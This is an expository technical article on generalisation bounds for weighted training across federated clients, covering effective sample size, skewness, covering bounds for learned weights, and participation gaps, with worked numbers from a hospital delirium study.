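# Generalisation bounds for weighted training on heterogeneous data sources, and how to choose client weights

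## Client weights, weighted risk and the choice of target

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own examples and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the models it receives. The clients' data usually differ in amount and in kind, so the server needs a rule for how much each client counts. It assigns the N clients non-negative client weights α_1, …, α_N that sum to one. Learning theory offers a way to reason about these weights by bounding the trained model's error in terms of the weights, the sample sizes and the differences between clients. Much of this theory applies to any training data from several sources, whether or not privacy keeps them apart.

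A study of Austrian hospitals shows how much the choice of weights can change one client's influence. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026) used the records of 29,479 patients in eleven hospital networks to predict delirium, an acute state of confusion, during a hospital stay. The smallest network had 552 patients in the study and the largest 6,624. In one network 11.4% of the patients had delirium, compared with 63.4% in the largest, which specialises in geriatric patients. Each network trained its own model, and the researchers averaged the eleven predictions. The geriatric network's share of the total weight is 9% if all networks are weighted equally, 22% if they are weighted by number of patients, and 47% if they are weighted by number of delirium cases.

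The researchers scored each scheme by the chance that it ranks a random patient with delirium above a random patient without it. On test patients from all the networks together, equal weights scored 0.794 and weighting by delirium cases scored 0.843. The gain was largest among the geriatric network's patients, from 0.831 to 0.915. In another network, where 14% of patients had delirium, the same change lowered the score from 0.851 to 0.841, well within the margin of error. The best weights seem to depend on which patients the model is for. The same question arises for weights used during training, which the theory mostly concerns, although the weights here were applied to finished predictions.

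### Risk, and bounds on it

A model h takes an input x, such as a patient's record, and returns a prediction h(x); the true answer is y. A loss ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number between 0 and B on how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected risk of h on a distribution D is its average loss on fresh examples from D:

L_D(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from D.

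Nobody can compute this, because D is unknown. What a learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on m training examples:

L̂(h) = (1/m) Σ_j ℓ(h(x_j), y_j).

Empirical risk minimisation picks the model with the lowest empirical risk from a fixed model class H, such as all linear classifiers. The chosen model's empirical risk is low partly by chance, and a generalisation bound limits how far the true risk L_D can exceed the empirical risk L̂. Under such a bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every h in H satisfies L_D(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ε. The margin ε shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for richer classes.

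There are two standard measures of richness. The VC dimension d of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in the plane in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so for them d = 3. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the resulting bound for a yes-or-no classifier's error rate:

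L_D(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √[(4/m)(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))].

This bound can be very loose. A linear classifier on the 627 features in the Austrian records has d = 628. With all 29,479 patients and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.69, which guarantees almost nothing about an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Such bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter, and in what proportion, than for predicting an error rate.

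Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Give each training example a random sign σ_j, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and see how closely the losses of the best-suited model line up with the signs:

R(H) = E[sup_h (1/m) Σ_j σ_j ℓ(h(x_j), y_j)],

where sup_h stands for the largest value over all h in H. The bound is then

L_D(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2R(H) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Some authors, Redko and colleagues among them, put the factor 2 inside the definition.

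### Where the weights enter training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg). McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Client i has m_i examples, and m is the total across clients. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a list of parameters w_t.
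2. Each chosen client splits its examples into small batches. Batch by batch, it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, for one or more passes over its data.
3. Each client returns its new parameters w^i to the server.
4. The server takes the weighted average Σ_i α_i w^i as the next model w_{t+1}, with α_i = m_i/m.

The client weights enter at step 4. Suppose all clients take part and each takes a single gradient step of size η, using all its data. Client i returns w_t − η∇L̂_i(w_t), where L̂_i is its empirical risk. The server's average is then w_t − η Σ_i α_i ∇L̂_i(w_t), which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the weighted sum Σ_i α_i L̂_i.

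With several local steps, the match is only approximate. McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging the parameters of two neural networks can, in general, give an arbitrarily bad model. In their test on handwritten digits, averaging worked poorly when the two networks started from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters, as clients do in every round of FedAvg, the average had a lower loss than either original network. The bounds apply to the weighted sum itself and do not show how closely FedAvg minimises it.

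Step 4 does not require α_i to equal m_i/m, and researchers are still testing other choices. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which teams redesigned the averaging step for a model that outlines brain tumours, with data from 23 medical sites. Adaptive averaging improved the results. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (Nakai-Kasai and Wadayama, 2026) adjusts the weights in every round. On handwritten digits split very unevenly over ten clients, this method reached 88.2% accuracy, against 83.0% for FedAvg. On a more even split of dog photographs it did slightly worse than FedAvg, 88.1% against 88.9%. The method also rescales the averaged model, so the gain on the digits may not come entirely from the weights.

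### What the weighted sum estimates

The weighted empirical risk is

L̂_α(h) = Σ_i α_i L̂_i(h) = Σ_i (α_i/m_i) Σ_j ℓ(h(x_ij), y_ij).

Each example from client i therefore has weight α_i/m_i. Pooled weights, α_i = m_i/m, give every example weight 1/m, as if all the data were in a single dataset. Under equal client weights, a patient in the smallest Austrian network would count twelve times as much as a patient in the largest.

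Choosing client weights means choosing a target population. Let D_i be client i's distribution and L_i(h) the expected risk on it. Picking client i with probability α_i and then drawing an example from D_i gives the mixture distribution D_α = Σ_i α_i D_i. The expected risk on this mixture is L_α(h) = Σ_i α_i L_i(h). In the Austrian data, the share of patients with delirium in the target population is 30% under pooled weights, 25% under equal weights and 41% when clients are weighted by delirium cases.

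For a model and weights fixed in advance, L̂_α(h) is an unbiased estimate of L_α(h), because each L̂_i(h) has expectation L_i(h) and expectation is linear. The estimate can be biased if the weights depend on the data. For example, two clients might have the same distribution and one example each, with a model that errs half the time. If the learner puts all the weight on the client with the lower loss, L̂_α(h) is 1 only when the model errs on both examples, so its average is 1/4, while the true error rate is 1/2. Choosing the model by its training loss also biases the estimate downward, and the complexity terms in the bounds account for this.

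### Whom the model is for

Weighted training represents the mixture D_α, which can differ from the target distribution D_T, on which the model is meant to do well. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) criticised work on federated learning for mostly leaving the target unspecified. There are at least five candidates for D_T.

The default is the pooled mixture, with weights m_i/m. It suits cases where future users will resemble the pooled training data, but Mohri and colleagues see little reason to expect that. In their example, most of the training data comes from expensive phones owned mostly by technical users, while most phones in use are of another kind and have different users. The counts m_i also depend partly on who happened to be online or charging a phone at the time.

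The target may be one client, such as a hospital that wants a model for its own patients and hopes to improve it using the other clients' data. The systematic review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* describes a method of this type, FedWeight. The target hospital sends the others a statistical description of its patients, which they use to reweight their own patients during training. FedWeight therefore assigns weights to individual patients rather than to whole clients.

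The target may also be separate from the clients. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) assume in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* that the learner has a small, trusted reference dataset from the target and a lot of data of doubtful quality from elsewhere.

A phone maker is more likely to care about a typical new client. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat clients as random draws from a population and the target risk as an average over that population. Two gaps separate training loss from performance on a new client. The out-of-sample gap is the difference in performance between participating clients' training data and their unseen data. The participation gap is the further difference between clients who took part and clients who did not. Yuan and colleagues found participation gaps in all six tasks they tried. The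 gap was clear when they grouped handwritten digits by writer, but it nearly vanished when they created artificial clients with uneven shares of each digit, so experiments on artificial clients may understate the problem. Most theory ignores the participation gap, according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), and *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) still describes work on bounds specific to federated learning as in its early stages.

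The most cautious choice is to target every mixture at once. Mohri and colleagues seek a model that minimises the largest risk over all mixtures Σ_i λ_i D_i. If any mixture is allowed, that largest risk equals the highest risk on any single client, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member.

### Sampling error and mismatch

To compare the training mixture with the target one needs a distance between distributions, and it should register only differences that matter to the models in play. Konstantinov and Lampert use the discrepancy, the largest difference between a model's expected risks on two distributions:

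disc(D, D′) = sup_h |L_D(h) − L_D′(h)|.

Suppose H contains the model that predicts delirium for every patient. It errs on 36.6% of patients in the geriatric network and on 88.6% in the network with the least delirium, so the discrepancy between the two networks is at least 0.52. An older definition, which Redko and colleagues also cover, compares how often two models disagree on each distribution. It can be computed without labels, but it would not detect a difference between two hospitals that have identical patients but diagnose them differently.

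Now write L_T(h) for the expected risk on the target. Adding and subtracting L̂_α(h) and L_α(h) gives, for every h in H,

L_T(h) = L̂_α(h) + [L_α(h) − L̂_α(h)] + [L_T(h) − L_α(h)]

≤ L̂_α(h) + sup_g |L_α(g) − L̂_α(g)| + disc(D_α, D_T).

The middle term, S for short, is the sampling error on the mixture; the bound on it grows as the weights move away from the sample counts. The last term, M, is the mismatch between mixture and target, and more data from the same clients will not reduce it. Let ĥ be the model that minimises L̂_α, and h_T the best model in H for the target. Applying the inequality to ĥ, replacing L̂_α(ĥ) by the larger L̂_α(h_T), and then going back from L̂_α(h_T) to L_T(h_T) at the price of another S + M yields

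L_T(ĥ) ≤ L_T(h_T) + 2S + 2M.

Konstantinov and Lampert's main theorem has this form, but with the weighted sum Σ_i α_i disc(D_i, D_T) in place of M. The sum is never smaller than M and can be much larger. If the target is the pooled mixture and the weights are pooled, M is zero even when the clients differ, but the sum is not. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, derive several bounds with other distances and find the same trade-off in each.

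The Austrian figures roughly illustrate this. A network that trains alone has no mismatch with its own patients but has a small sample. The network with 740 patients scored 0.718 alone and 0.761 with the average weighted by patient numbers. The geriatric network, which has nine times as many patients and an unusual population, scored 0.911 alone and 0.889 with the average. The smallest network doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored 0.699 alone and 0.674 with the average, but its margins of error are wide.

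Researchers have proposed four main ways to set the weights. The first is to weight clients by sample count or equally, without measuring any distances between distributions. Konstantinov and Lampert estimate each client's discrepancy from the target and favour the closer clients, while penalising uneven weights. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2021) learns the weights along with the model and favours clients with low training loss, assuming that a much higher loss is a sign of corrupted data. Mohri and colleagues train for the worst mixture of clients, which shifts weight towards those with high loss.

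## The sampling error of a weighted average, derived step by step

The sampling error S is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between the weighted empirical risk and the expected risk on the mixture D_α. A small invented federation will supply the numbers. Client A has 1,000 examples, client B has 400 and client C has 100, so m = 1,500 and the pooled weights are 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. (In formulas, B still stands for the upper limit on the loss. The numerical examples set it to 1.)

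### From one model to all of them

Take a single model h, fixed before anyone sees the data. Each example of client i enters the weighted empirical risk with weight α_i/m_i. If the loss of h on client i has variance v_i, and the examples are independent, then

Var L̂_α(h) = Σ_i m_i (α_i/m_i)² v_i = Σ_i α_i² v_i/m_i ≤ (B²/4) Σ_i α_i²/m_i,

because a quantity between 0 and B has variance at most B²/4. Write V for the sum Σ_i α_i²/m_i. A model that errs half the time on every client reaches this limit, and the standard deviation of its weighted error rate is √V/2. That comes to 0.013 under pooled weights, 0.019 under equal weights and 0.05 with all the weight on client C.

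Training picks the model after looking at the data, so a useful bound has to cover every model at once. Let Φ be the largest amount by which the data understate the risk:

Φ = sup_h [L_α(h) − L̂_α(h)].

Replacing one example of client i with any other changes only one term of the weighted sum, so L̂_α(h) changes by at most α_i B/m_i. This bound holds for every h, so Φ also changes by at most α_i B/m_i. Under equal weights, replacing one example from client C can change Φ by up to B/300, compared with B/3,000 for client A.

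McDiarmid's inequality turns such limits into a probability. Suppose a function of independent variables changes by at most c_j when variable j changes. The probability that the function exceeds its mean by t or more is then at most exp(−2t²/Σ_j c_j²). Client i contributes m_i equal terms to the sum, so

Σ_j c_j² = Σ_i m_i (α_i B/m_i)² = B² V.

Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

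Φ ≤ E[Φ] + B√(V ln(1/δ)/2).

The last term is the confidence term. McDiarmid's inequality requires independent examples, but they need not be identically distributed, so differences between clients do not enlarge this term. These differences affect the bound only through the mismatch with the target.

What remains is the mean E[Φ], and the standard tool for it is symmetrisation. Imagine a second sample, the ghost sample, with the same number of examples from each client. The expected risk L_α(h) is the average of the ghost sample's weighted empirical risk. Since the supremum of an average is never larger than the average of the supremum,

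E[Φ] ≤ E sup_h Σ_i (α_i/m_i) Σ_j [ℓ(h(x′_ij), y′_ij) − ℓ(h(x_ij), y_ij)],

where the primes mark ghost examples. A real example and its ghost come from the same distribution D_i. Swapping them flips the sign of their difference and leaves the expectation as it was, so one can multiply every difference by a random sign σ_ij at no cost. The supremum then splits into a ghost part and a real part with equal expectations. The result is E[Φ] ≤ 2R(α), where

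R(α) = E sup_h Σ_i (α_i/m_i) Σ_j σ_ij ℓ(h(x_ij), y_ij)

is the weighted Rademacher complexity. It measures how well one model can fit random signs on all clients together, when each example counts as much as it does in training. Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L_α(h) ≤ L̂_α(h) + 2R(α) + B√(V ln(1/δ)/2).

The same argument works with the sign of the gap reversed. S takes the gap in absolute value, so to bound it we apply the argument in each direction with failure probability δ/2, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).

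The theorem in the preprint by Mohri and colleagues has a factor of 2 in front of the complexity, but the proof omits it at the step that bounds E[Φ] by the complexity. Konstantinov and Lampert prove a version with a larger confidence term, 3B√(V ln(4/δ)/2). They replace R(α) with its value on the actual sample, which a learner could in principle compute. This replacement requires another use of McDiarmid's inequality. With δ = 0.05 and pooled weights, their confidence term is 0.115, compared with 0.032 for the version above.

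### Effective sample size and skewness

The bound for ordinary training has 1/m where this one has V. So 1/V acts as a sample size, and its usual name is the effective sample size:

n_eff = 1/V = 1/Σ_i (α_i²/m_i).

*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) credits the idea of an effective sample size, n_eff, to a 1992 article by Leslie Kish on weighting in surveys. For the three clients, n_eff is 1,500 under pooled weights, about 667 under equal weights and 100 when client C gets all the weight. Under equal weights, client C accounts for 74% of V, although it holds only 7% of the examples.

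A short calculation shows how n_eff depends on the distance from pooled weights. Let p_i = m_i/m be the pooled weight of client i. The chi-squared divergence of α from p is

χ²(α‖p) = Σ_i (α_i − p_i)²/p_i = Σ_i α_i²/p_i − 2Σ_i α_i + Σ_i p_i = mV − 2 + 1.

Hence mV = 1 + χ²(α‖p). Mohri and colleagues call this quantity the skewness, and it equals m/n_eff. The χ² divergence is never negative and is zero only when α = p, so only pooled weights give the smallest possible V, which is 1/m. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) describes skewness as interpolating between the ordinary bound for m examples, which applies at pooled weights, and the ordinary bound for m_i examples, which applies when all the weight is on client i.

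Because the divergence is quadratic, small departures from pooled weights reduce n_eff only slightly. Tripling client C's weight from 0.067 to 0.2, while clients A and B keep their ratio, lowers n_eff from 1,500 to 1,167. Raising it to 1/3 in the same way lowers n_eff to 700, only slightly higher than with equal weights for all three clients.

V is convex in the weights, so it is largest when the smallest client has all the weight. The largest possible skewness is m/m_min, where m_min is the size of the smallest client, and this ratio is 15 in this federation. Mohri and colleagues give the maximum as the largest 1/m_k in both the preprint and the published version. That would be 0.01 here, which is impossible because skewness is at least 1.

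The square root of V also improves on cruder measures of uneven weights. Mohri and colleagues compare it with a 2015 bound by Liu, Zhou and Luo that grows with √m times the largest single-example weight, max_i α_i/m_i. Suppose one client has a single example and weight 1/√m, and another has the remaining examples and weight. The older quantity then equals 1 however large m is, while √V shrinks roughly as √(2/m). For equal weights on the three clients, the older quantity is 0.129 and √V is 0.039.

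Pooled weights minimise this bound but not necessarily the actual variance, because the derivation replaced every client's loss variance v_i with the same worst-case value. For a fixed model, the actual variance Σ_i α_i² v_i/m_i is smallest when each weight α_i is proportional to m_i/v_i. If a model errs on 10% of client A's examples and 50% of client C's, its loss variances are 0.09 and 0.25. Minimising variance alone would then give each of client A's examples about 2.8 times the weight of each of client C's.

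Independence matters more in practice. If client C's 100 records came from 20 patients with five nearly identical records each, they would carry about as much information as 20 examples, but they would still enter n_eff as 100. Brock and Nagler, who study data that arrive over time, use the same kind of construction, with blocks of repeated observations. Their bounds for dependent data include extra factors that grow as the dependence gets stronger.

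### The VC version, and how loose it is

The complexity R(α) depends on unknown distributions, so it can't be computed directly, but for classifiers with 0–1 loss it can be bounded using the VC dimension d. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d ≤ m can produce at most (em/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on m examples. By Massart's lemma, if K vectors have length at most r, their expected largest inner product with a vector of random signs is at most r√(2 ln K).

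To combine them, code a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as +1, and give each example its training weight α_i/m_i. Every pattern is then a vector of length exactly √V. The lemmas give

R(α) ≤ √(2V d ln(em/d)) for losses of −1 and +1.

This is the lemma of Mohri and colleagues, with V written as skewness over m. Their proof has a stray factor of 1/m in the Massart step, which does not belong there because the vectors already contain the weights. The lemma itself is correct. A 0–1 loss is half of a ±1 loss plus a constant, and the constant averages out against random signs, so the complexity halves:

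2R(α) ≤ √(2d ln(em/d)/n_eff) for 0–1 loss.

Take d = 100, which a linear classifier with 99 features would have, and δ = 0.05.

| Weights | Effective sample size | Skewness | Confidence term | VC bound on 2R(α), 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1,500 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Equal | 667 | 2.25 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Client C only | 100 | 15 | 0.12 | 2.72 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is already empty for equal weights. Whether it is also empty for pooled weights depends on how the term is counted. Mohri and colleagues' lemma gives a term of 1.41, but on a scale where losses span 2 rather than 1. On the 0–1 scale the term is 0.70. But the guarantee for the trained model contains 2S, which brings the VC contribution back to 1.41. The ready-made form in Mansour and colleagues is looser still, allowing an excess error of about 2.0 under pooled weights before any mismatch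 is added.

The entry for client C is larger than necessary because the logarithm includes all 1,500 examples, though only 100 have any weight. Counting only the 2^100 possible patterns on those 100 examples reduces the term to 1.18. To push the pooled term below 0.1, the federation would need about 169,000 examples, more than a hundred times what it has.

The bound does not certify any model here, but it can still rank weights, because for given m and d every entry in the last column is the same number times √(1/n_eff). The entry for equal weights is 1.5 times the entry for pooled weights, whether the true constant is 0.7 or 0.07. This ranking is only as reliable as the bound's dependence on n_eff, which is not an artefact of the proof, because the weighted error of a model that errs half the time has a standard deviation of exactly √V/2. The published version by Mohri and colleagues cites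 a 2010 theorem by Cortes and colleagues for a lower bound of this kind.

The square-root rate may be too pessimistic for some losses. Brock and Nagler show that with squared loss, and under conditions that keep the clients' distributions comparable, the excess error can fall in proportion to 1/n_eff. At this faster rate, uneven weights increase the error by a larger factor, so equal weights would give 2.25 times the error of pooled weights instead of 1.5 times.

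### When the weights come from the same data

The derivation so far assumes the weights are chosen before seeing the data. For each weight vector, the bound can fail with probability up to δ, so a learner who chooses the weights after seeing the data may pick one for which the bound fails.

Suppose 100 clients each hold 100 examples from the same distribution, and a fixed model is wrong half the time. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term for each client is 0.122. For a client chosen before seeing the data, the observed error rate falls more than 0.122 below one half with probability 0.6%, well within the 5% that δ allows. But if the learner puts all the weight on the client with the lowest observed loss, the same bound fails 45% of the time.

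Two of the methods that choose weights by minimising a bound have this gap. Li and colleagues prove their bound for fixed weights, then fit the weights to the losses on the same training data. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove theirs for fixed weights, then set the weights using discrepancies estimated from the training data. The theorems therefore do not cover the weights these algorithms produce, though the algorithms may still work well.

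*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) faces the same problem when it combines two estimates of accuracy using a weight computed from the evaluation data, and it lists three standard remedies: sample splitting, a finite grid of weights, and bounds that hold for every weight at once. With sample splitting, the learner chooses the weights on one part of the data and trains on the rest, so the fixed-weight bound stays valid but fewer examples are left for training. With a grid of K candidates, one applies the fixed-weight bound to each with failure probability δ/K, so ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). Choosing among ten weightings this way enlarges the confidence term by only a third.

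A learner who may pick any weights at all faces infinitely many candidates. The covering argument reduces them to a grid. Choose K_ε weight vectors such that every possible α has a grid point α′ with Σ_i |α_i − α′_i| ≤ ε. Apply the fixed-weight bound to every grid point with failure probability δ/K_ε, and then count what changes in moving from α′ to α:

1. The expected risk changes by at most Bε/2, because the changes in the weights sum to zero and each client's risk lies between 0 and B. The same holds for the weighted empirical risk, so together they cost Bε.
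2. Twice the complexity, 2R(α), changes by at most Bε, for the same reason.
3. √V changes by at most ε/√m_min, by the triangle inequality.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, for every h in H and all weights α at once,

L_α(h) ≤ L̂_α(h) + 2R(α) + 2Bε + B(√V + ε/√m_min)√(ln(K_ε/δ)/2).

Mohri and colleagues need a bound of this type because they train for the worst mixture, and which mixture is worst depends on the data. Their theorem includes the correction from step 1 but omits those from steps 2 and 3. The proof bounds the complexity and skewness at the grid point, while the theorem states them at α. The omitted corrections are small when ε is small.

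The number of clients enters through K_ε. Mansour and colleagues build a grid in which each of the first N − 1 weights is a multiple of ε/N and the last is whatever remains. This takes about (N/ε)^(N−1) points, so

ln K_ε ≈ (N − 1) ln(N/ε).

For three clients and ε = 0.001, the grid has nine million points, but the logarithm of that number is only 16. Under pooled weights, the confidence term, including the small corrections, rises from 0.03 to 0.08. The increase is much larger with many clients. For 100 clients with 100 examples each, the term rises from 0.012 to 0.24.

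More clients of the same size would not help. If every client has k examples, then m = Nk, and under pooled weights the main part of the term is close to

B√((N − 1) ln(N/ε)/(2Nk)) ≈ B√(ln(N/ε)/(2k)).

Each new client adds k examples and one more weight to choose. Their effects on the sampling error cancel, so the error depends on k, the number of examples per client. This is a reason to group similar clients before learning any weights, as Mohri and colleagues recommend when there are many clients.

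Restricting the weights is another way to limit how much looser a bound becomes when it must hold for many weight vectors at once. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) describes covering numbers as the standard method and gives an alternative for weights near a reference, such as the pooled weights. Its bound holds for all weight vectors whose absolute differences from the reference sum to less than 1, and it equals the fixed-weight bound at the reference. It also allows a separate weight for every example. According to *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2023), the proof resembles those of uniform bounds for classification margins, and the result applies to many earlier reweighting methods.

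Brock and Nagler prove a lower bound for estimating a mean when the data fall into blocks with different means and each weight vector selects one block. An error bound that holds for all the weight vectors at once must include the logarithm of their number. With one block per client, that logarithm is ln N, which is far less than the (N − 1) ln(N/ε) from the covering argument. Their example shows that choosing weights unavoidably adds some error, but a much smaller bound than the covering argument provides may still be possible.

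### Joint complexity and the looser sum

A cheaper bound does exist, though it pays in another place. Apply the ordinary bound to each client separately with failure probability δ/N, and average the results with weights α_i. Because the N inequalities all hold together, so does every weighted average of them. Mohri and colleagues give this as an alternative theorem. For every h and all weights α,

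L_α(h) ≤ L̂_α(h) + Σ_i α_i [2R_i + B√(ln(N/δ)/(2m_i))],

where R_i is client i's own Rademacher complexity, computed from its m_i examples. The price of choosing the weights is now only ln N. In exchange, the joint complexity R(α) has become the sum Σ_i α_i R_i, which is never smaller. In R(α) a single model has to fit the random signs on all clients, whereas in the sum each client may use the model that suits its own signs best.

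The weighted sum of the clients' complexities R_i can be √N times the joint complexity. Suppose the class contains two models, one always right and one always wrong. On k examples, the better fit to random signs is the average of the signs if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its expected value R_i is about 0.4/√k. With N clients of k examples each and equal weights, the weighted sum is also about 0.4/√k. The joint complexity uses the average of all Nk signs, so it is about 0.4/√(Nk). For 100 clients, the sum is ten times the joint complexity.

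For VC classes, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the joint complexity grows with √V and the sum grows with Σ_i α_i/√m_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ_i α_i/√m_i is at most √N times √V. In the three-client federation, the two compare as follows.

| Weights | Joint: √V | Sum: Σ_i α_i/√m_i |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Client A only | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Equal | 0.039 | 0.061 |
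| Client C only | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The looser form is larger, and it also ranks choices of weights differently. It is a sum that is linear in the weights, so it is smallest when the largest client has all the weight. It is therefore smaller for training on client A alone than for training on all 1,500 examples, even if all three clients have the same distribution. That ranking is plainly wrong, so choosing weights by minimising a valid bound can lead to a bad choice.

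Neither of the two bounds for learned weights is always smaller. With d = 100 and pooled weights, the complexity and confidence terms add up to 0.79 in the covering bound and 0.99 in the client-by-client bound. With all the weight on client C, the two complexity terms are equal, but the client-by-client bound is smaller because its confidence term is 0.14, compared with 0.31 in the covering bound. Mohri and colleagues left open whether one bound could improve on both.

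The sum Σ_i α_i R_i matters because Konstantinov and Lampert, as well as Li and colleagues, start from it but drop it when they choose weights. They reason that each R_i can be replaced by an upper bound that does not depend on the distribution, such as one based on VC dimension. These bounds should be the same for every client because the model class is the same, and since the weights sum to one, the sum would then be constant.

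But the limits that Konstantinov and Lampert list in their appendix all shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so they are equal across clients only if the clients have equally many examples. In the federation here, client C's limit is 3.2 times client A's. The sum therefore depends on the weights. It is about 1.5 times as large under equal weights as under pooled weights, and 2.4 times as large with all the weight on client C.

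When clients have equal sizes, the sum is the same for all weights only because it is a loose bound. The joint complexity still depends on the weights. For 100 clients with 100 examples each, its VC bound is ten times as large with all the weight on one client as with pooled weights, ignoring the logarithm.

The VC bound above justifies the step better than the original argument does. By that bound, the joint complexity is at most a constant times √V, and the confidence term is also a constant times √V. Both therefore penalise uneven weights in the same way, and a single penalty λ√V can replace them. However, λ would be much too small if it were set from the confidence term alone. With d = 100, m = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the VC bound contributes 27.2√V and the confidence term 1.2√V. Konstantinov and Lampert avoid this problem by choosing λ through cross-validation on their trusted reference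 data, which can account for the complexity term without computing it.

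## Weights by sample count, or equal weights for every client

Pooled weights require only the clients' sample counts, and they minimise the sampling term. If the clients are alike, or the target is the pooled mixture, the mismatch is also zero, so estimating other weights cannot improve the bounds. The server knows the counts before training, so the fixed-weight bound applies without the extra terms that learned weights require.

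Equal weights are just as simple, but they increase the sampling error. Setting α_i = 1/N in the formula for the effective sample size gives

n_eff = N²/Σ_i (1/m_i),

which is N times the harmonic mean of the client sizes. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest members. Suppose a fourth client with five examples joins the three-client federation. Under equal weights n_eff drops from 667 to 75, while under pooled weights it rises from 1,500 to 1,505. The same quantity appears in a recent bound by Chang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Stability for Orthogonalized Matrix Momentum with Client Sampling*, for a variant of federated averaging that orthogonalises each update. Their theorem has no term for how much the clients differ, because it compares training loss with expected risk on the same weighted mixture. It therefore leaves open whether that mixture is the right target.

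### A typical client as the target

Equal weights can be the better choice, despite their drawbacks, when the model is for a typical client rather than a typical example. A phone maker that wants word suggestions to suit the average user should not let people who type all day dominate the training. Practice is divided. FedAvg weights clients by sample count by default, but Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, describe the unweighted average over users as the standard loss in federated learning. Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Data Streams*, list both weightings as common choices and connect equal weights with fairness to each client.

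The two-level model, in which clients are independent random draws from a population P and examples are random draws from each client, makes "typical client" precise. The target risk averages over the population:

L_P(h) = E[L_D(h)], where D comes from P.

The error of the weighted empirical risk then splits into two parts:

L_P(h) − L̂_α(h) = [L_P(h) − L_α(h)] + [L_α(h) − L̂_α(h)].

The first bracket is the participation gap and the second is the out-of-sample gap. More examples from the same clients shrink only the second. To measure both, Yuan and colleagues recommend a three-way split that holds out some clients entirely and some examples from each remaining client. The difference between the model's loss on the held-out clients and its loss on the held-out examples gives the participation gap. Holding out only clients, or only examples, cannot separate the two gaps. In two text-prediction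 tasks, Yuan and colleagues saw signs that the model was overfitting to the participating clients themselves.

### Bounds for clients that never take part

Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, prove bounds for this model when each of the N clients has k examples. Let ĥ minimise the average training loss and let h* be the best model in the class for the population. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

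L_P(ĥ) − L_P(h*) ≤ c₁B√(d/(Nk)) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2Nk)) + c₂B√(d/N) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first two terms come from unseen examples and the last two from unseen clients. With 100 clients, 100 examples each, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two confidence terms are 0.012 and 0.122. Collecting ten times as many examples from each client lowers the first to 0.004 and leaves the second unchanged. Recruiting ten times as many clients lowers them to 0.004 and 0.039. For clients that never take part, the number of participants matters most.

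Hu and colleagues also prove faster rates under a Bernstein condition, which says that any model with close to the lowest risk makes predictions close to those of the best model. Squared loss with a convex model class satisfies it. In the most favourable case, and ignoring logarithms, the excess risk is of order 1/(Nk) on the participants' mixture and 1/(Nk) + 1/N on the population. The slower rates, 1/√(Nk) + 1/√N, also hold for some unbounded losses, but losses with heavier tails give even slower rates. All these results compare ĥ with the best single model. If the clients differ greatly, that model may be poor, and Hu and colleagues warn against expecting one common model to work well.

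Their bound for bounded losses has an obvious weakness: the terms for unseen clients remain even when all clients are identical and the participation gap is zero. *Generalization in Federated Learning* gives a bound without this defect. Imagine two candidate clients for every place in the federation, with a coin toss deciding which one takes part. Let I_V be the information that the trained model carries about these coin tosses, and I_U the corresponding information about which examples the clients trained on. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between population risk and training loss is at most

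√(2I_V/N) + √(2I_U/(Nk)).

The first term vanishes if the clients are identical, because the model then carries no information about the coin tosses. If every coin toss can be inferred from the model, I_V equals N ln 2 and the first term is 1.18, so the bound guarantees nothing. The 1/√N rate therefore depends on I_V staying bounded as clients join. In tests on small images with neural networks of up to about a million parameters, related bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured gap. The clients were artificial, each with images from two blocks of a dataset sorted by label. Such splits can hide the participation gap, so this may have been an easy test.

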